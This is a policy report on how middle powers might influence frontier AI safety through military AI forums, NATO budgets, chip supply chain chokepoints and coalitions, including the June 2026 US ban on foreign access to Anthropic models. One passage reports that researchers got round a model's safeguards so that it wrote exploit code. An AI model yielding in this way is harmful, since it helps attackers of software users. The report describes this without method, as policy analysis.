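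Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members signed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), according to the list published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The eight missing are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the three Baltic states border Russia or its ally Belarus and depend heavily on American protection, so they had good reason not to sign something Washington had refused. However, Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. Research on NATO budgets suggests that fear of losing protection can make a state pay more towards an alliance. It may also make that state less willing to disagree with its protector.

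The text calls for human responsibility throughout a system's life, testing, and respect for international law. It leaves out three recommendations from the expert commission that advised the summits, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising because no nuclear-armed state voted for a 2025 UN resolution on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

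REAIM may have its most lasting effect at the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the second called for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Without those two governments, the subject would probably have reached the UN later, or in a form that covered only autonomous weapons. REAIM has not changed American policy, which moved in the opposite direction over the years the summits were held.

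### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Autonomous weapons are systems that find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed that a group of experts should draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

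Smaller states did much of the pushing for binding rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the group that led the call for a binding text. Belgium is the only NATO member among them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A Swiss ambassador chaired the conference, and his government called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

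The majority got drafting to begin but could not get past the same consensus rule that limits small states in NATO. They now have two years to produce a text that would at least be ready if American policy changed.

Even a binding treaty might not cover the way armed forces use frontier models. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that military investment in AI is going into semi-autonomous weapons, where a person makes the final decision, and into systems that support human decisions. Maven is a decision-support system. A commander who approves its suggestions too quickly would still count as a human in charge, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent this.

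### Will more defence money pay for safety?

At The Hague in 2025, under strong American pressure, NATO allies pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. Of this, 3.5 percent of GDP is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, including protecting networks and infrastructure. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* calls "unleashing innovation" an important part of the pledge, but none of the money is reserved for AI safety.

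Testing frontier models could plausibly count towards the 1.5 percent, as network protection or civil resilience, and it would be cheap. An ally with a GDP of €300 billion could spend up to €4.5 billion a year under that heading, and about €7 million would match Britain's spending on its AI Security Institute as a share of GDP. Lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for not testing. But a government gets the same credit for a euro spent on drones as for a euro spent on testing. The 1966 theory of alliances predicts that it will buy drones, because they protect its own territory while testing mostly benefits others.

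Cyber defence is an exception because it protects whoever pays for it. A NATO official said in December 2026 that the alliance's cyber defence spending had risen tenfold (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*). This is a kind of safety spending because it limits what attackers can do with a capable model, but it doesn't make the model itself safer. It also makes NATO a bigger customer of the companies whose models it worries about.

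Allies could still have leverage over developers as customers that they lack as regulators. They could refuse to pay for a system until the supplier shared its test results and promised to report incidents. Every ally has to approve the common budgets, so even Luxembourg could insist on this. No ally is publicly known to have tried, and one that did would delay equipment that the others wanted quickly. The allies have agreed to review the balance of their spending in 2029, which would be an easier time to ask.

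## Chip supply chains in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

NATO members deal with AI companies as customers, but companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, chemicals, memory and processors that developers need to train frontier models. Each of the four countries has a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot easily replace. If selling something indispensable can get a weaker state heard on AI safety, these four have the best chance.

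### Making an advanced AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of AI chips, the first step in making them, and most of the specialised software they use is also American, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

A factory then prints the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the coating. The factory washes off the soft photoresist, etches the exposed surface with a corrosive chemical, removes the remaining photoresist and repeats the cycle for the next layer.

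Printing finer circuits requires light of a shorter wavelength. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and can make chips down to the generation known as 7-nanometre. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and make the finer generations, including the leading AI processors.

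The processor also needs memory close by to access a model's parameters quickly. Manufacturers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the stacks to the processor.

| Step | Main supplier | Rough share of the world market | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100 percent | None |
| DUV immersion machines | ASML, Netherlands | Most of it | Nikon, Japan |
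| Photoresist for the finest chips | Several Japanese firms | About 90 percent | Small American and South Korean producers |
| Machines that apply and develop photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Japan | About 90 percent | A few smaller Asian firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 80 percent | Micron, United States |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90 percent | Samsung and Intel |

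The EUV figure is exact, but the other percentages are rounded industry estimates from around 2025, and memory market shares change quickly. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points along the supply chain where one region holds over 65 percent of the world market, so the United States, China and others also have chokepoints.

ASML's EUV machines are the hardest product in the table to replace. To make EUV light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second and heats each one to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Dylan cites estimates that the technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year.

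### Who decided to restrict ASML

The United States has spent several years trying to stop China from making advanced chips, and it needs Dutch cooperation to do that.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | Controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both governments | An unpublished deal to limit exports of DUV immersion machines |
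| June 2023 | Netherlands | Export licences required for ASML's most precise DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | American licences required for some less precise Dutch machines, if they would make advanced chips |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Some existing licences revoked |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the less precise machines replace the American ones |
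| December 2024 | United States | Controls on re-exporting ASML machines from third countries |

Japan faced the same American request and introduced its own controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose such rules because "the Americans need us too". Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested that claim by interviewing former senior officials from both governments.

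The American chip export controls of October 2022 hurt American companies first. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of them, called them a "down payment" to show allies that Washington would bear costs too. The Dutch restrictions came months later, and the Dutch government let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

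The interviews suggest that these gains were smaller than they looked, and that influence ran mainly from Washington to The Hague. The two governments had agreed on the delay in advance as part of the deal. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was still shipping, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted the company's chief executive, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon afterwards. Interviewees agreed that the Netherlands would not have restricted the machines when it did without American pressure.

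The Netherlands gained a year of extra sales, and in September 2024 it recovered the power to decide on licences for the less precise machines. It could also tell Beijing that it had acted under American pressure, but it lost some freedom to set its own trade policy. The financial cost has been modest so far, because demand for AI chips elsewhere has more than replaced the lost business. ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

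### The American bill of 2026

In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill covers more DUV machines than the current rules do. It could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026).

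Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, lobbied against the MATCH Act in Washington in June and told his parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Parliament wrote to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, sought European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Jetten also planned to raise the bill with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

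On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate's banking committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that negotiators had by then replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the ASML bill too broad and that it might be delayed until the next year.

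The softer rule and the possible delay would both help the Netherlands. Dutch lobbying may have contributed to them, but Japanese toolmakers also stood to lose, and Gallego still expects Congress to support tighter limits on China. The Dutch have been trying to keep a decision-making power they already had, which is much less than changing how the United States governs its own AI companies.

### Why nobody has asked for safety

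None of the four countries is publicly known to have used its place in the supply chain to obtain a safety commitment from a developer or a great power. The Dutch asked Washington for time and for control over their own licences. South Korea's waivers from the US protected its own chipmakers. The export controls probably slow the training of frontier models in China, but they don't require any developer to test a model or report an accident.

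Security is the most obvious reason. American forces help defend Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Taiwan depends on American support against China, which threatens to take it by force. Governments in that position are reluctant to start a quarrel over how OpenAI tests its models, especially if American defence policy treats those models as an asset.

These states also have less leverage over the United States than their market shares suggest. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, its subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source, and the machines contain American-designed chips. Washington can therefore use its foreign direct product rule, which one official described to Dylan as a "pistol on the table", to control goods made abroad with American technology or software.

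None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed cited Dutch retaliation as a reason to hold back. They said they held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared that allies would stop using American parts. These accounts may be self-flattering, and Dylan has published only a preview of the research. The Dutch never threatened to stop deliveries to American allies or companies, so nobody knows how Washington would have reacted. But if the interviewees are right, Dutch influence rested largely on American goodwill, which a new administration can withdraw.

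A supplier country that stopped sales would hurt its own companies first. ASML spent about €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. It sells to chipmakers, which are several steps up the supply chain from AI developers. If ASML stopped delivering new machines, TSMC could keep using its existing ones, and phone and car makers would suffer alongside AI companies. OpenAI might not notice for a year or more. Withholding spare parts and engineers would have a faster effect, and withholding South Korean memory would probably have the fastest, because every new AI processor needs memory.

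Customers also look for substitutes once a supplier has threatened them. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly says that export limits only push Chinese companies to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the South Korean case lends the argument some support. Replacing EUV would take much longer than replacing a chemical. Canon has worked for years on a method that stamps circuits onto the wafer, but it still can't make stamps that last.

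Both great powers can retaliate. According to Brookings, Washington could respond to middle powers that organised against its wishes with, for example, stricter licences for advanced processors, tighter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that when China blocked exports of chips made by the Dutch-based company Nexperia in 2025, carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks.

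Suppliers also compete with one another. Nikon would welcome orders for DUV machines that ASML turned down, and Micron would welcome customers that SK Hynix refused. The Elcano Royal Institute describes similar competition among EU governments for chip factories, and says Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time.

### What it would take

Dylan sets three conditions for a middle power to have real leverage over a great power: the great power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, it would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and the middle power can survive retaliation long enough to matter. ASML's EUV machines meet the first condition but probably not the other two.

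A simple example with invented numbers shows why one supplier acting alone would lose more than it gained. Suppose a safety commitment would leave the United States 60 units worse off and each of five supplier states 20 units better off. If one supplier stops deliveries, the United States loses only 10 a month, because stockpiles, existing machines and rival firms cover much of the gap. The supplier also loses 10 a month, 4 in sales and 6 through retaliation. After two months, it has lost as much as it would gain from the commitment, so it has no reason to go on. The United States can work this out in advance, and it waits because it would lose 20 by waiting and 60 by conceding.

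If all five stop together, no rival fills the gap, and factories soon run out of supplies they use up every day, such as photoresist. The United States loses 30 a month, which is less than five times 10 because a factory that lacks one vital input loses little more by lacking another. Suppose Washington raises its total retaliation only from 6 to 10, or 2 per supplier, because punishing all its suppliers at once would push up its own costs. Each supplier then loses 6 a month and can hold out for just over three months. By then the United States would have lost 100, so it would do better to concede and lose 60.

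The coalition would still be fragile. Any member could drop out and still benefit if the others succeeded without it. Washington could also offer one member a private deal worth more to it than the commitment.

The example also suggests that suppliers could make the task easier by asking for less. If the commitment cost the United States 15 instead of 60, even a lone supplier willing to hold out for two months would have a believable threat. Commitments this small might include telling allied governments about serious incidents within a few days, or letting their institutes test a model before release. A supplier could also check whether the other side had complied with either of these, whereas nobody could check a promise to "make AI safe", and a dispute over whether a developer had kept it could last for years.

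Supplier states might also gain a way to check how much computing power a developer uses. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, with the aim of catching smugglers. Supplier states could ask for similar information about the largest American data centres, although American companies would resist.

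A threat to stop all EUV deliveries would not be believable, because it would wreck ASML. Smaller steps, such as slowing approval of new export licences or pausing servicing for one type of machine, would be easier to carry out and reverse. The supplier should say beforehand exactly what would end the restriction. The American rule of October 2023 is a useful model because it stopped applying to the Dutch machines once the Netherlands adopted equivalent controls.

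Brookings opposes using these supply positions to apply pressure, arguing that it would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. That is a strong argument against public threats, but a weaker one when Washington is asking for something. In January 2023 the United States wanted Dutch and Japanese export controls, and the two governments could have made a modest request about AI incidents in return. Few people in either government were thinking about frontier AI in those terms at the time. They may be better prepared for the next such request, particularly if Congress passes the MATCH Act and Washington spends 150 days seeking allied agreement.

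People who recommend using chip supply chains as leverage seldom do so to improve AI safety. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, and the research group Forethought both propose it mainly as a way to keep access to frontier models.

### A seat in Pax Silica

The suppliers can already meet through Pax Silica, a US-run initiative that coordinates supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute. An earlier American initiative, Chip 4, had tried to bring Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together with the United States. The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU that week (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica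 declaration*, 2026), although France had at first opposed joining. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration without signing it, according to Phoenix TV's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026).

Supporters say membership brings influence even though the declaration is not binding. Atreyi Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that it lets Singapore take part when the United States discusses joint ventures in chip production, and gives it some protection against supply shocks. The Elcano Royal Institute also expects members to get priority over ordinary customers if supplies run short. But it thinks Washington will decide what membership is worth, since the declaration creates no new instruments.

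The Dutch experience is discouraging. The government waited to join until it could join with European partners. Its minister signed on the same trip that he lobbied against the MATCH Act, and the cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would help persuade Congress. Less than six months later, the bill was close to being added to the defence package. Membership may have helped to soften the servicing rule, but no published account says so.

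Membership may also limit what a state can do about safety. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under Pax Silica that commits them to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to those countries that called signing Pax Silica a commitment and ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The obvious target was China's new AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover groups unconnected to Beijing, so it could also cover suppliers who organised to ask for safety commitments. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

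Members seem to have a say in practical matters such as shipping and investment. For example, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), the United States announced a scheme at the June summit for members that ship AI goods through Panama. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the EU could use the same meetings to agree privately on one small safety request and when to make it. They would need Taiwan's quiet consent, and they would need to agree among themselves not to take orders that another member had turned down.

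## The American withdrawal of foreign access to frontier models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from its two newest models. Neither the Netherlands nor any other American ally had access when the Dutch signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but it is the clearest test so far of what allies can do when the US government withholds a frontier model.

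### From release to restoration

Foreign access had been growing before the withdrawal. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Many of the new organisations were software suppliers or came from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offered the EU access in early June after weeks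 of talks.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Trump administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order in a letter on the evening of Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

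On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The same day, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations in Anthropic's programme had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because the company was still discussing their access with the government.

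### The legal tool and the reasons for using it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

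Lutnick cited as legal authority a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He also cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked the power to do so. The military intelligence rule names specific countries, so it is an odd basis for a ban that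 covered Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls within weeks.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that much weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

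The official who spoke to Axios also gave a broader reason, saying that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute with the company. The government's similarly cautious limits on GPT-5.6, a rival's model, make that explanation less likely.

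### Lobbying and the summit in Évian

Allied governments complained publicly but cautiously. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was "not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

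Keir Starmer's government privately lobbied the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but a source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The same article reports that hospitals and financial firms suddenly lost tools they had built into their work. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, though, so few organisations can have come to depend on it.

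The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed wider access with Lutnick, and diplomats described a plan to admit "trusted partners", which could be either countries or companies, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). On the last day, Trump, Emmanuel Macron and other leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards. Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this account to two anonymous sources and reports no binding commitments.

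An American-led coalition would have suited the companies, which already deal with Washington and wanted their foreign customers back. It would also have put the US government in charge of the rules just after it had cut off its allies' access to the models.

The leaders did commit to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, as quoted in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models. The commitment on evaluations largely overlaps with the work of the network of AI safety institutes, and it does not guarantee testers access to a model.

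### Did allies help to restore access?

There is no public evidence that small and middle states helped get the controls lifted. Anthropic describes a settlement between itself and the US government. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and government researchers tested the filter. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited his department's new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

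The timing also suggests that allies made little difference. On 12 June an official had already said the restrictions might last a few weeks, and they lasted 18 days. The first relaxation came nine days after the Évian lunch and helped only American organisations. If allied lobbying had driven the decision, some allies would probably have been among the first to benefit.

Allied complaints may have helped to get "trusted partner" access discussed, but the models would probably have returned at about the same time without them. Washington had its own reasons to lift the controls. The ban on foreigners had also cut off American customers, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders at firms including Nvidia and Adobe had signed a letter against it. While Britain was still lobbying, insiders already expected Trump to lift the ban for everyone rather than exempt one country. The best argument for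 allied influence is that Lutnick lifted the controls worldwide five days after The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported on negotiations between the EU and the White House.

Allies had little to bargain with. Anton Leicht told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. The Netherlands supplies ASML's chipmaking machines, which America needs. Its trade minister was in Washington that month, but there is no public sign that the Dutch government linked the machines to the ban.

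### What control over access can buy

Access to a model is a club good, and in June 2026 Washington withdrew it from all its allies in one evening.

Washington does not seem to have demanded anything from allies in return for restoring access. The EU signed Pax Silica during the ban, but the Dutch had been waiting to join with European partners. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The ban clearly made Anthropic more compliant. The company had refused to pause a release when officials asked, and within three weeks it had promised them much closer cooperation. This gave other developers reason to question how voluntary the government's testing scheme was.

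The threat of withdrawing access has limits. Banning foreigners meant losing American users too, though that problem will shrink if developers learn to verify nationality. The value of access also depends on the alternatives. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best models and cheaper ones the "frontier premium" and expects Washington to restrict access more aggressively if it grows. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. If so, denying access to any one model would lose most of its effect within a year, but the threat would return with each new generation of models.

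Excluding foreign users also removes some of the public benefit of access. A French or Japanese company that uses Mythos to repair widely used software also protects American users of that software. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis, without improving America's own readiness.

### Quieter about safety, or readier to organise?

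During the ban, allied leaders mostly asked for access. They said little in public about whether Anthropic should have released the models, or whether Amazon's finding was serious. That is understandable, since a government can't easily call a product dangerous while asking to have it back. Carney, who had called in January for middle powers to work together against greater ones, accepted American leadership of an AI coalition five months later.

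The ban also strengthened the case for organising, but mainly to secure supply. Politicians from across the spectrum in France and the Netherlands called for "AI sovereignty", according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). AI sovereignty usually means domestic models and data centres. A European frontier model would protect Europeans from an American cut-off, but would not necessarily be safer.

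Some people did make the connection to safety. On 16 June, policy advisers and officials met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. One adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that middle powers needed a coalition to change this. Another participant said that staff at several American developers privately wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported these remarks without naming the speakers, so it is hard to know how many people share their views.

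Governments' later actions are better evidence, and they varied. The EU demanded information from Anthropic under the AI Act even though its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted access to the company's models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain, which has no comparable law, was preparing in October to call for international regulation just as it regained the access it had lost. Dependence probably makes governments more careful while they have a request pending in Washington, but a legal power of their own seems to protect them from that pressure better than good relations do.

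### What allies have now

Britain lost early access to models for testing. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain why. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had since dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

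Allied influence is a more plausible explanation for this reversal than for the restoration in July, because this one benefited one ally in particular. Britain also had something to offer, since its testers had found weaknesses that American companies then fixed. But no public account explains why the American government changed its decision.

| Who | Access to restricted or unreleased models |
|---|---|
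| Britain's AI Security Institute | Testing before release, if the developer agrees |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 since September, but not Mythos 5.1 at that time |
| European Commission | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and a legal power to demand access to models on the EU market |
| NATO | OpenAI's Daybreak cyber models, for vetted users |

The Commerce Department can restrict access again whenever it sees fit. The June executive order asks developers to let American agencies test new models for 30 days before release, but the government has not published the framework that implements the order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A "trusted partner" programme gives selected companies early access, but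 its terms are obscure, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes general confusion about it. An ally therefore cannot tell what it would have to do to qualify.

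## Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. He argued that countries that negotiate alone with a great power bargain from weakness and compete with each other to be the most obliging. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that none of them would have to choose between the great powers and the largest technology companies. He did not propose a treaty or a budget for this work.

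Governments, researchers and campaigners have put forward five kinds of coalition, some of them before Carney spoke.

| Proposal | Aim | Members | Means | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules and testing | Make developers test models and report incidents | Britain, Canada, France and Germany at first | Testing institutes and market rules | Tens of millions a year per country |
| A jointly built frontier model | Access that Washington cannot cut off | Allied democracies without the United States | Pooled money, computers and researchers | About $500 billion over four years |
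| A treaty led by the great powers | Delay superintelligence until it is safe | The United States and China, then everyone | Limits on training, chip tracking, inspections | New AI abilities forgone |
| A treaty forced on the great powers | The same | Middle powers | Economic pressure and threats of sabotage | A possible break with the United States |
| Mediation | An agreement between Washington and Beijing on loss of control | Britain, through the G20 | Diplomacy and testing expertise | Small |

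### What governments have signed and funded

At a June meeting in Ottawa, one policy adviser complained that Carney's speech had led to little, BetaKit reported. Governments have since agreed on three texts.

The first is the appeal that Finland and Norway launched at the UN on 21 September. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want independent evaluators to test models before release, with enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds. They describe the testing as mandatory but ask AI companies to arrange it, and the companies cannot bind one another.

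Estonia and Latvia signed, although both had stayed out of the A Coruña declaration on military AI. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list, so the group began without the states best able to test AI and without most of those that supply the chip industry. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions.

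Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and work on compatible security standards. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, and they announced no funding. Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, which is practical but does little to make the partnership independent of Washington.

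OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the third text, the Paris Call of 9 November, and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). President Emmanuel Macron had earlier held talks with about 50 participants, who backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text was too weak. Mistral's signature is a reason for caution, since the company did not keep the promise it made in Seoul.

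The clearest new funding is private. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, equivalent to the whole fund roughly every 18 minutes. No government has publicly committed staff or a budget to a coalition as such.

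The other proposals are mostly speeches. In April, Britain called for closer work with France, Germany and Canada. Its foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, planned to urge international cooperation in July, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). In September, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told the UN that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency.

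### Shared rules and testing

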